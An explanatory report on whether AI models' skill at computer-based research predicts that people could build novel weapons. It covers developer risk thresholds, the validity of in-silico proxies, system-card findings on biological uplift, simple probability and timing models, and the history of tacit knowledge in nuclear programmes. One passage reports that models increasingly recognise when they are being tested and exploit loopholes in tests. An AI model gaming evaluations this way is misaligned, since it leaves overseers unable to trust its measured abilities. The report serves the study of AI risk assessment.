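# Whether AI skill at computational research predicts the building of novel weapons

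## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do much of the research that scientists and engineers do at a computer. They survey literature, write and run simulations, analyse data and propose designs. The companies that develop these models, and the governments that oversee them, want to know whether this skill predicts that a person or state using such a model could build a working weapon, particularly of a kind nobody has built before. Most tests of AI models run entirely on computers, so the answer depends on how well success in these tests predicts success in a workshop, a laboratory or the field.

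Suppose an engineer asks a model to design a new kind of pump. An hour later she has drawings, a parts list, a stress calculation and a simulation in which the pump runs smoothly. A good team might have produced the same work. She still doesn't know whether a workshop can cut the parts, whether the seals will hold, or whether the pump will run for longer than a minute. She can't find out by rereading the files, because they would look just as good if the pump leaked.

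Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) is a real case with the same gap. Anthropic, which develops Claude, had several models write control software for a small drone, fly it in a simulator, study the flight records and revise the code. Its researchers noted that language models cannot yet "mill their own airframes" and that nothing replaces hardware tests for engineering that has to work reliably on a battlefield. They still expect progress on the simulated tasks to carry over into real improvements, but that inference from the simulator to the world needs its own support.

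### Why assessors measure general research skill

When a weapon exists, testers can list roughly what a person would have to know and do to make it, then check how much a model helps with each item. They have no such list for a weapon that nobody has invented.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the dangerous abilities that the company tests for, illustrates the difficulty. OpenAI tracks an ability closely only if it meets five conditions. One is that there is an identifiable causal pathway from the ability to a severe harm. Another is that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". The ability to build a weapon that nobody has imagined fails both conditions, however deadly the weapon, because nobody can describe the pathway or write the test. The framework does cover new biological threats, because OpenAI already tracks biology,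 so the gap is limited to weapons outside every field on its list. The first, beta version of the framework, from 2023, had included a process for identifying "unknown unknowns". The 2025 version may soon change too. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

So assessors measure something broader, which is general research skill. Their reasoning is roughly that inventing a weapon takes research, so a model that is better at research in general brings many products of research closer, including weapons. A high score might then serve as a warning even when nobody can name the weapon.

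Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains a clear case of this substitution. One of its thresholds covers models that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. Anthropic says it evaluates only AI research for now because AI research probably suits the current strengths of AI models, is "more tractable to assess" than the other fields, and, if accelerated, could by itself quickly bring on all the other dangers.

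These reasons support different conclusions. If AI research speeds up the arrival of stronger models, and stronger models later help with weapons, then AI research is a cause of the danger and deserves measurement for its own sake. A separate question is whether a model that is good at AI research today is also good at developing weapons today. Researchers can do nearly all AI research on computers, unlike most weapons development. A reader of the score has to decide which conclusion it is meant to support.

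Defence researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States have taken a similar approach. In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) study how AI changes science and technology as a whole, while other groups study particular threats. Their practical reason is that analysts can often give useful warning about a class of threats more easily than they can work out how to create one, for instance when the worry is that an adversary will find a new type of strategic weapon. They also argue that for decades American researchers could judge what rivals might achieve by looking at what they could achieve themselves, since everyone drew on the same science and faced the same limits of talent and time. That comparison may no longer work if AI systems explore paths people have not considered. Generous and colleagues concede that there is almost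 no ability to forecast such breakthroughs, and they recommend a large effort to try, by setting AI to work on these problems at scale and seeing what it finds. That would be more direct than a general score, but much more expensive.

The question is somewhat urgent. *The International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which models become more capable quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so governments can act too early on weak evidence or wait too long for strong evidence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes one school of thought that expects sufficiently advanced AI to make novel weapons possible, including new weapons of mass destruction. For a government that takes this expectation seriously, a test is of little use once the weapon exists. Such a government also can't assume a model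 is safe because it has shown nothing alarming so far. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), developers and users often discover unexpected abilities only after a model's release, and current tests cannot yet rule out a specific harmful ability.

### Skill at the computer and success in the world

Computational research competence is skill at the research people do on a computer: reading literature, simulating, analysing data and proposing designs. It excludes buying materials, running a furnace, repairing an instrument and recognising that a sample looks wrong. Some of the skill those tasks require is tacit knowledge, which is know-how that nobody has written down and that may be impossible to write down.

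Physical realization means turning a design into a material, device or agent that works as designed. Some problems don't require this step. Generous and colleagues give the example of new algorithms for factoring large numbers, which matter for breaking codes. They estimate that an AI system could generate and test a thousand candidates in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. Once an algorithm factors the number, nothing remains to be built, and the computer that produced the algorithm can confirm that it works. The pump in the earlier example has to be built before anyone can confirm that it works, and so does a weapon made of metal, chemicals or living material.

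Scientists use "in silico" to describe work done on a computer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which is about help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, uses the phrase in a table of earlier studies to distinguish one with 57 novices from another that took place in a "wet lab", a laboratory where people handle real materials. An in-silico proxy is a score on computer-only tasks that someone treats as a sign of what people could achieve physically. For example, "This model solved 70 per cent of the simulated design tasks" is a measurement, and the score becomes a proxy when somebody concludes from it that a team with the model could build the device.

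For this reason *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a paper on controlling the use of AI for weapons, argues that policymakers should treat benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) as "measurement claims" rather than neutral tests. The paper also calls for benchmarks that check whether a model can design something new, whereas older ones check whether it can describe something known. Such a test would be harder and probably more informative, but the model would still produce only a design.

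*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026; hereafter *Principles and Guidelines*) sets out standards for experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without AI. It warns about measures that are "easy to score but misaligned with the real capability question". A typical fault is to measure only the part of a task that the model makes easier. For weapons, that part is likely to be the work done on a computer.

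Uplift is the difference between what an actor achieves with AI and what the same actor would achieve with other available means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* collects some of the ways organisations use the word. The research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, applies the term to studies of how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks in the real world. Anthropic also uses it with reference to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers, but gives no method for measuring it. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and has used it for the change in performance from one model version to the next, which could be large without any human having achieved anything.

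The word also suggests improvement, unlike a neutral term such as "treatment effect". It is better to allow for a zero or negative effect, because a person may spend months following confident advice that is wrong.

The size of the uplift depends on the baseline as much as on the AI. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. The same help would look smaller if compared with today's search engines and freely downloadable models. Uplift also depends on the actor. A novice may gain an explanation that every specialist already knows. A capable actor, meaning a state or organisation that already has skilled staff, workshops and test sites, may gain nothing from that explanation but a great deal from an extra thousand simulations. In its drone study, Anthropic similarly distinguishes small groups that gain expertise they never had from states that are short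 of analysts or engineers. It notes that it did not measure uplift directly.

### What counts as a novel weapon

A novel weapon is one whose working principle or combination of parts has never been fielded before, so no specific test for it exists. The parts may be old. The first tanks, used in 1916, combined an engine, tracks, armour plate and guns, all of which already existed.

People also speak of AI and "new weapons" when they mean that AI could help somebody make a known weapon more cheaply. The weapon is the same, but more people can afford or manage to make it. Testers can base their tests on the weapon and the steps needed to make it, since both are known. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, distinguished the danger that AI could enable non-experts to create existing weapons from the danger that it could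 help experts create more novel agents. Anthropic and OpenAI make a similar distinction in their thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

Improving part of an existing weapon is also different from building a novel one. Better control software for a familiar type of drone could matter a great deal in a war, but armies already field such drones, and an assessor can state what better software should do and test for it. Anthropic's simulated flights test this kind of improvement. A good result in them is evidence about a known engineering task, and applying it to weapons without precedent would require a further argument.

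The boundaries are not perfectly sharp, because a new biological agent can be novel in its details and still belong to a class that experts have studied for decades. Some existing tests will then apply to it. OpenAI's term "net new" can also mislead, because it covers any outcome that could not be achieved at the same scale, by the same kind of actor or for the same cost without advanced AI. A very old weapon that AI brought within reach of a small group would be net new but not novel.

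### Five levels of realization

"It works" can mean that a simulation ran without errors or that a factory delivers the product every week. This report uses a five-level scale to separate such meanings. It is a working scale for this question, not an official standard, and can be illustrated with a new alloy.

1. Designed: a researcher computes that a certain mixture of metals should be light and should keep its strength when hot. All that exists is a file.
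2. Made: a laboratory melts the metals together and obtains a small sample with the composition and internal structure that the design specified. Nobody has yet put it under load.
3. Worked once: a sample on a test rig meets the target for strength and heat.
4. Works reliably: every batch meets the target, including batches that other people make from another supplier's metal.
5. Usable in quantity: a plant produces the alloy by the tonne, and customers can store it, shape it and put it to use.

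A project can stop at any of these levels. The metals may separate as they cool, so that the computed alloy never forms. A sample may pass its test because of a chance impurity in that one melt. A large block cools more slowly than a small one and may have a weaker structure, a problem the laboratory would not have seen in small samples.

Computer-only tests provide information about the design level. If the simulator is faithful, ten thousand successful simulated flights may give better grounds than ten for expecting a real flight to succeed, but the drone is still a design. Software differs slightly because the finished code is itself a working component, though the weapon it is meant to steer still has to be built.

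How far up the scale a project must go depends on who is running it. A group planning a single attack might need a device that works once. An army that intends to rely on a weapon needs thousands that will work in the rain after two years in storage.

### Four claims that often run together

"AI can help people build new weapons" can express at least four claims, and each can be true while the others are false.

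Someone may mean that the AI's design will work. This claim is about the design alone, so its truth doesn't depend on who has the file. Somebody competent has to build and test the design to settle it.

Or the claim may be that a person using the AI will succeed. That also depends on the person's skill, money, equipment and patience. Someone who doesn't know how to handle the materials can fail even with a sound design, while a skilled team may start from a flawed design, find the flaw in the first test and finish with a working device. Settling this claim therefore requires people to attempt the task, some with the AI and some without, because checking designs isn't enough.

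A third possibility is that a project will finish sooner. This claim mostly concerns capable actors, who might well have succeeded anyway. If AI lets a state laboratory build a weapon in seven years instead of ten, it has not changed whether the weapon gets built, though the three years could matter very much to a rival. Generous and colleagues warn that AI will push the timetables of defence planning and scientific progress out of step. Faster computational work shortens the whole project only if the project is not held up by something else, such as waiting for a test site.

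The remaining claim is that more actors will be able to try. More attempts can raise the chance that at least one succeeds, even when nearly all of them fail. If, for illustration, ten groups each have an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. With a hundred such groups it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, even though no group has become better at building the weapon.

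## What it takes for a research score to predict a working device

All four claims are about events outside the computer. A score from a computer-only test is evidence for any of them only if high scorers also tend to do well outside the computer. Psychologists faced this problem long before AI, when they had to find out what aptitude tests could predict, and people who assess AI have adopted some of their vocabulary.

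### Three kinds of validity

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses two of the psychologists' terms to criticise the tests for "AI scientists". These are language models equipped with literature search, software tools and memory for research.

A test has construct validity if a high score reflects the ability that the testers want to measure. Bisht and colleagues cite a case in which models earned top scores on questions about chest X-rays without receiving the X-rays. The wording of the questions probably gave the answers away, though nobody knows exactly how. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes a milder case. On one long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77 where an earlier model had scored 0.81. Anthropic found that the newer model wrote shorter answers and skipped small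 steps that earn points, and it doesn't think the model became any worse at the work. The problem may be growing, since Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are in a test and exploit loopholes in it.

Ecological validity is how closely the tasks resemble real work. A research project runs for weeks or months, and each answer changes the next question, whereas many benchmarks test single predictions. Bisht and colleagues give the example of the search for solid battery electrolytes, the materials that carry charge inside a battery. A model may predict conductivity very well but be little help in deciding which candidate to make, or whether a disappointing measurement is a mistake or a discovery. They cite an evaluation of more than 25,000 runs by AI agents in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of the runs and revised a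 belief after a contrary result in only 26 per cent of cases, failures that a test made of single questions would miss.

Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts the later outcome it is used to forecast. An air force can measure it directly by giving every applicant an aptitude test, training them all, and recording who qualifies as a pilot. If 80 of the 100 highest scorers qualify but only 30 of the 100 lowest do, the test has some predictive validity, even if its puzzles look nothing like flying. A very realistic flight simulator might predict worse. Realism is a reason to expect that a test will predict success, but the air force still has to check this against a record of outcomes, including those of the people who scored badly.

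### Why nobody can check the score directly

The equivalent record for novel weapons would be a set of AI-designed weapons that people had tried to build, including the failed attempts. No such set is publicly known. A state that had one would keep it secret, and no responsible researcher would create one to calibrate a test. A single confirmed success would show that an AI-designed weapon can work, but assessors would still not know how often a model with a given score leads to a working weapon.

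All the evidence is therefore by analogy. Researchers can look at fields that do have recorded outcomes, such as new alloys, drug molecules, drone software, past weapons programmes and novices at a laboratory bench, and argue that novel weapons would behave similarly. Some of these analogies are better than others. Bisht and colleagues argue that the difficulty of automating a science depends on how easily and completely a system can learn that it is wrong. In mathematics, software can check a proof within seconds. In materials science, a standard quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only a proxy for stability, while trying to make the material can take months, and someone still has to interpret the result. A physical weapon is much more like a material than a proof, so even an impressive record in mathematics is weak evidence about a model's ability to help build weapons.

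Bisht and colleagues argue that AI systems cannot yet make discoveries in the natural sciences on their own, but they accept that these systems already work well as collaborators. The people on a weapons project could notice evidence the AI had ignored and decide what to try next. The failures that Bisht and colleagues list are therefore better evidence of what a model would achieve alone than of what a team using it would.

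*The LLM Mirage* describes what can go wrong when governments rely on a proxy without deciding what it should measure. American rules came to treat the amount of computation used to train a model as a sign of how dangerous it was, and a 2023 executive order set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The paper points out that such a threshold misses harmful systems below it and catches harmless ones above it. Ukrainian forces, for example, use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. The paper recommends measuring demonstrated effects instead. That is good advice for targeting software, which testers can run, but a novel weapon has no effects to measure until someone has built it. A research score is surely more closely related to the danger than a count of operations, but nobody can yet calculate how many dangerous cases it would miss or how many false alarms it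 would raise.

### The thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers use research scores to help decide what to do with a new model. OpenAI has two levels for biological and chemical weapons, High and Critical. A model at the High level gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. A model at the Critical level could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, comparable to the agents that American health authorities place in their most dangerous class. A model also counts as Critical if, connected to laboratory equipment, it could complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat without human help. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

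Both parts of the Critical definition describe events in the physical world, but OpenAI says its routine tests, which it calls "scalable evaluations", measure proxies. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the level. OpenAI can then check that sign with a "deep dive", such as questioning by experts or a wet-lab study. This procedure is sensible and is the closest a developer can come to validation, but even a wet-lab study compares the score with success at a permissible task, not at building a novel weapon. The evidence is even less direct for chemistry, because OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses their results to represent chemical ability as well.

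Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at a Critical level, in September 2026, for cybersecurity. The gap between test and outcome is much narrower in that field. One condition for the level is that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Testers can run an attack program on a copy of such a system and see whether it gets in, without manufacturing anything first.

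Anthropic also has two levels. CB-1 covers significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 covers novel weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. This means a well-resourced team could use the model to take a new agent from design to deployment, including checking that it works, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

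OpenAI's Critical level thus describes something an expert could achieve, whereas Anthropic's CB-2 describes a person the model could replace. Anthropic's version has the advantage that testers can compare a model with specialists, but it assumes that rare expertise is the bottleneck in making a weapon. If the bottleneck were in production, a model could replace the specialist without making a weapon much more likely. OpenAI makes a similar judgment about nuclear weapons, which it studies but does not track as closely as biology. Its framework says that basic design information is public, but that a builder would still need classified expertise and would face physical barriers such as access to fissile material and specialised equipment.

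### The evidence in the 2026 system cards

In the June 2026 card, Anthropic offers two computational tasks as evidence about CB-2. It ran both with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, on unpublished data, so the models could not have seen the answers in training.

In one task, the model receives RNA sequences, each with a number from an experiment it is told nothing about. It has to predict the numbers for other sequences and then propose new sequences that should score as high as possible. Since 2018, Dyno has given the task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology, who had two to three hours to complete it. Anthropic ran Mythos 5 on the task eight times, with a two-hour limit on running its tools. Its average score was above the 75th percentile of the human scores for design and above the 90th for prediction, and one of the eight runs produced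 a better design than any person had.

The other task concerns the protein shell of a harmless virus that carries gene therapies into cells. The model estimates how likely each of 1,000 altered versions of the shell is to assemble properly, and Dyno compares the estimates with real measurements. The score is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen working shell above a randomly chosen failure. Mythos 5 had the highest median score under every condition. Anthropic was most interested in the condition where the models received training data from a related type of the virus. Several other models scored worse with this data than without it, while Mythos 5's score stayed about the same, which Anthropic took as a sign of better scientific judgment.

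On the five-level scale, the shell task concerns whether a design for one component of a technology already in use would pass from "designed" to "made". It is more informative than most computer-only tests because the right answers come from a laboratory. Making one component is still far from building a weapon, and Anthropic describes both tasks as early indicators, "necessary but insufficient". The skill is necessary only for weapons whose development involves designing biological sequences. For those weapons, a low score would be reassuring, but a high score would not settle whether one could be built. A low score would not be reassuring about a new chemical agent, for instance.

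Anthropic's strongest evidence for CB-2 came from an exercise in which six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both quality and feasibility, which suggested to Anthropic that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but with only six teams, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by chance alone, so the specialists could still have had a modest advantage and been unlucky. All six teams used the model, so there is no measure of how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. The graders also judged only written plans, which nobody carried out.

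### Significant uplift below the threshold

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 does not cross CB-2. In the same card, it wrote that the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and that it could probably speed up expert teams developing a novel biological weapon and materially raise their chances of success. These findings are consistent because uplift is the difference a model makes to what an actor achieves, while CB-2 is about replacing a particular kind of expert. A model can provide the first without doing the second, just as an excellent research assistant can make a laboratory much more productive without being able to run it.

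According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 lacked the abilities for which a team would want a world-class specialist. It reliably recombined published knowledge but rarely produced an approach that the reviewers considered new. It tended to accept the user's framing and sometimes carried out plans despite having detected flaws in them. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to work out catastrophic biological scenarios, and criticism exposed a critical gap in every plan. Anthropic also gave weight to its general experience that models do worse in real settings than on well-specified tests, and that getting the best out of them takes both scientific skill and skill with language models. The company could not physically validate the biological designs from its tests, so it could not directly assess whether they would work.

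The lack of validation supports neither side, since an untested design might fail or might work, and Anthropic treats the missing evidence as a further limitation on its conclusion. The company called the judgment "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models and thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. Its safeguards did not depend on that judgment. Anthropic gave the general public Fable 5, the same model with filters that block frontier biology research, and let only vetted users apply for the biological abilities of Mythos 5. In July it again treated a new model, Claude Opus 5, as CB-1 but not CB-2, and in September it judged Mythos 5.1 the same way, "with some uncertainty".

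An AI system that falls below a threshold based on substitution can therefore still pose considerable danger. How much danger depends on what the actor using it can do apart from design.

### A chain of four steps

Suppose that a working device requires a sound design, the right parts, successful fabrication and successful testing. The probability of getting all the way is

P = design × parts × fabrication × testing

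where each figure is the chance of succeeding at that step given success at the steps before it. The figures below are invented, and only the pattern matters.

| | Small group | Capable actor |
|---|---|---|
| Design is sound | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Obtains the parts | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| Fabrication succeeds | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Testing succeeds | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Working device | 0.12% | 6.1% |
| Working device if AI raises design to 0.8 | 0.96% | 48.6% |

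AI makes the design step eight times as likely to succeed, which raises both actors' chances of building a working device eightfold. But the small group's chance rises by about 0.8 percentage points and the capable actor's by about 43, because the probabilities of success at the later steps multiply to 0.012 for the group and 0.608 for the capable actor. Even with a perfect design, the group would have a 1.2 per cent chance of building a working device.

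In this example, even if the score measured the design step perfectly, the chance of a working device at a given score would differ by a factor of about fifty depending on who holds the design. How well the score predicts success also depends on who is trying. Among capable actors, a sound design would often make the difference between success and failure, so the score would predict well. It would predict very little among small groups, because almost all of them would fail whatever the score.

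Giving both actors the same starting figure is artificial, because a state laboratory probably already has better designers. If its design step started at 0.4, the improvement to 0.8 would only double its chance of success, from 24.3 to 48.6 per cent. The eightfold ratio depends on the invented starting figure, which a real assessor would also have to estimate.

The same arithmetic fits Anthropic's two statements about Mythos 5. If a world-leading specialist would raise the capable actor's chance of success at the design step from 0.1 to 0.8, and the model raises it only to 0.3, the model is far from replacing the specialist. It still triples the actor's overall chance, from 6.1 to 18.2 per cent.

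The small groups' gains still add up over many attempts. With these figures, the chance that at least one of a hundred groups succeeds rises from about 11 to about 62 per cent, though this depends heavily on the groups succeeding or failing independently.

### When the steps affect one another

Multiplying the four figures is sound, because the probability of any sequence of events can be written as such a product. But changing the first figure while leaving the other three alone is doubtful.

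A better design may be easier to build, particularly if the designer chose it for that reason. Suppose that the small group's new design also doubles its chance of success in fabrication, from 0.2 to 0.4. The overall chance becomes 1.92 per cent, sixteen times the original. But a new design may also be harder to build. Experts who tested Mythos 5 for Anthropic found that it over-engineers, producing complicated designs when simpler ones would be more likely to work. If such a design cut the chance of success in fabrication to 0.05, the group's overall chance would be 0.24 per cent, only twice the original despite the eightfold improvement in design.

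AI may also help directly with the later steps, by advising on suppliers or workshop faults. Anthropic's five teams reported moderate to high help from AI at most stages, and the least with acquisition and production, which correspond roughly to parts and fabrication. This is weak evidence because it rests on the teams' own impressions from planning on paper, but it gives no reason to think that the later figures rise as fast as the first.

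The chain also doesn't allow for returning to an earlier step. A capable actor whose device fails a test can find the fault, correct the design and try again, so a flawed first design need not end the project. Retrying raises the actor's chance of success without AI, so a better first design may make less difference.

A subtler error is to multiply the average success rates of separate steps when successes or failures share a cause. If half of all groups succeed at each of the four steps, multiplying gives 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. But if groups with a skilled technician pass every step, groups without one fail, and half the groups have one, then 50 per cent finish. An assessor who tests each step on a different set of people and multiplies the averages would miss this. The success rate for each later step has to be measured in groups that completed the earlier steps, which are probably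 better than average.

Different groups can also share a cause of failure. If a hundred groups get the same design from an AI system and it is wrong, they all fail. With the figures for small groups, if each design has a 0.8 chance of being sound, the chance that at least one group succeeds is about 56 per cent when they share a design and 62 per cent when their designs are independent. If the chance of a sound design is 0.1, these fall to about 7 and 11 per cent. Sharing a design makes it less likely that at least one group succeeds, but if the design is good, several may well succeed at once.

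Some evidence suggests that AI designs would cluster in this way. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers to propose new hypotheses extending about a hundred published papers in materials science and biology, then measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. For the materials papers, average similarity was 0.64 between answers from different providers and 0.72 between repeated answers from a single model. The effective number of distinct ideas was 2.9 when ten hypotheses came from one model and only 3.6 when they came from ten different models. In Anthropic's trial, all five teams used the same model and chose the same general class of agent. The teams may have agreed because the choice was obvious, and hypotheses about published papers are not weapon designs. Still, an assessor who counts a hundred AI-assisted groups as a hundred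 independent attempts is probably overcounting.

### How much time faster computer work saves

A capable actor that would have succeeded anyway gains mostly time. Let f be the share of the original project time that goes into computational work, and let s be the factor by which AI speeds up that work. The rest of the project takes as long as before, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers use the same formula, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program will run if they speed up only part of it.

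If computer work takes up 30 per cent of the time in a ten-year project and AI makes that work ten times faster, it shrinks from three years to 0.3. The other seven years do not change, so the project takes 7.3 years and is 1.37 times faster overall. Even if the computer work took no time, the project would still take seven years, so the speed-up cannot exceed 1.43 times.

In Anthropic's crop exercise, the graders judged that the teams' plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The teams needed two days, so s was about 36 for the planning. If AI sped up all the computational work in the ten-year project by that much, the project would finish 1.41 times faster, which is close to its ceiling and hardly better than with a factor of ten. A project that was 95 per cent computational would run 6.9 times faster with a factor of ten and more than 13 times faster with a factor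 of 36. An assessor who knows s but not f therefore knows rather little about when the weapon will arrive.

The ceiling of 1.43 holds only while the other seven years stay fixed. If better simulation let the engineers skip a quarter of the physical work, that work would take 5.25 years and the whole project 5.55, making it 1.8 times as fast as the original. But faster design might also produce many more candidates to test. If testing them stretched the physical work to nine years, the project would take 9.3 years and most of the gain would be lost. The formula also assumes that the two kinds of work never overlap. In many projects the designers work while the workshop builds the previous version, and if the workshop is slower, speeding up the design work only makes the designers wait longer.

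## Tacit knowledge and the limits of written instructions

Building a novel weapon involves design, parts, fabrication and testing, and a better design adds little if the later steps stay hard. They may stay hard because the people who are good at them can't fully explain what they do. Language models learn largely from written text, so a model could score very well on computer-only tests and still lack knowledge that workshop and laboratory staff never wrote down.

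Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in mid-twentieth-century Britain, famously described tacit knowledge as the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". According to Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Polanyi had a political motive. He feared that states would take over the planning of science, and he had a reason for them to leave scientists alone if the essential knowledge was too personal for officials to possess. Historians kept the idea for other reasons, such as the history of the cyclotron, an early machine for smashing atoms. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on it in the 1930s, yet other laboratories often could not build one without one of Lawrence's students. Even Merle Tuve, among the best experimental physicists of the decade, brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure he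 succeeded.

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could write down but haven't, because they want to keep it secret, don't realise that others need it, or don't notice that they know it. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the trained body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people learn it by taking part, as a cyclist learns how drivers and riders give way to one another in a particular city.

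Text can convey relational knowledge completely once somebody thinks to write it down. Somatic knowledge is a mixed case. A physicist can write out the mechanics of balancing on a bicycle, and a robot might be able to use the equations, but reading them doesn't enable a person to ride. Collins thought no text could convey collective knowledge, because applying a community's rules takes a feel for its habits, which keep changing.

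Iran's engineers had the materials and plenty of information for making centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, but many of their machines destroyed themselves. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, explains that technicians had assembled them with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat and skin that threw them off balance. The engineers found this out by trial and error, and lost a number of machines and probably some weeks of work. The missing knowledge was of the relational kind, because they could have written it down once they had learned it.

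Skill can also be built into equipment. Dennis describes the early years of PCR, a method of copying DNA, when each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Laboratories now buy a machine and train people to use it. Whether a task requires tacit knowledge therefore depends on when it is attempted and what equipment an actor can buy.

### The case that nuclear weapons depend on it

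MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied these ideas to the atomic bomb. Their argument has four steps:

1. Designing and making nuclear weapons takes judgement and craft that nobody has fully put into words.
2. People acquire this judgement by working beside someone who has it, or by going through the same trials themselves.
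3. Drawings, data and instructions are therefore not enough, and a group that has only documents must re-create the missing skill.
4. If all design work stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, the skill would die out. Anyone who wanted the weapon again would have to reinvent part of it, so in a limited sense the world would have "uninvented" it.

Part of the evidence for the first step in the article, which MacKenzie reprinted with small changes in *Knowing Machines* (1996), comes from interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. Several designers called their work an art. One had tried to write a classified textbook on weapons design but couldn't, because the subject was "too dynamic". A newcomer with the right physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One interviewee counted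 only about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s. A source on production likewise conceded that "documentation has never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication", and that plant workers learned to fill the gaps.

These witnesses had a motive to stress tacit knowledge. Their laboratories were resisting a ban on nuclear tests, and a designer whose judgement depends on testing has a good argument against a ban. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but reply that the few laboratory members who favoured a ban didn't deny the role of tacit knowledge, and that the computer specialists didn't claim their programs were sufficient, though they might have liked to. That helps, but most of the interviewees had spent their careers on highly refined weapons with little margin for error, and some conceded that simpler weapons leave more room for error.

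Some physicists underestimated the work needed to build the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos, and the evidence for this doesn't depend on anyone's testimony about their own importance. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, warned his friend Edward Teller not to join the laboratory. According to a summary by MacKenzie and Spinardi in The Independent, his reason was that the work would be too easy. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who became the director, thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. That autumn, the first plan for the whole laboratory provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, roughly seventy times the planned total.

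Much of this growth came from practical work the physicists had taken for granted. They expected to get one major component from the military, but nothing suitable existed, so the laboratory had to do most of the design and testing. It hired an entomologist and other biologists because they were good at handling tiny samples. When the physicists moved into a less familiar area of fluid dynamics, their work became too mathematical, and much of the physical intuition reportedly came from conversations with Geoffrey Taylor, a visiting British specialist.

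Tacit knowledge explains only part of the figures. The laboratory also took on the purification of plutonium, which the early plans had left out, and it lacked some ordinary written knowledge from metallurgy and engineering. Still, the figures show that some of the best physicists then alive, who had most of the relevant theory, badly misjudged how far they were from a device. Anyone who estimates that distance from a design alone could make the same mistake.

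### States that had the documents

A detailed description of the American atomic bomb did not let the Soviet Union skip most of the work of building one. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, gave the description to Soviet intelligence, and the Soviet team decided to copy the bomb. No member of the team had worked on the original, so the case is close to a direct test of whether documents are enough. As MacKenzie and Spinardi recount, the copy took four years from the time Fuchs's material arrived, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, had to justify his request for 70 people, and he ended up needing many times that number. He later said that his scientists and engineers had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

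More than twenty members of Britain's wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the Americans' work. The first plan for a British atomic research establishment, covering reactors as well as weapons, allowed for fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the programme had over 5,000, more than 1,000 of them working on the weapon. The work took five years, and the British ended up changing the design they had meant to copy. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and still needed several years to master it. An American official remarked that a "cookbook design doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try".

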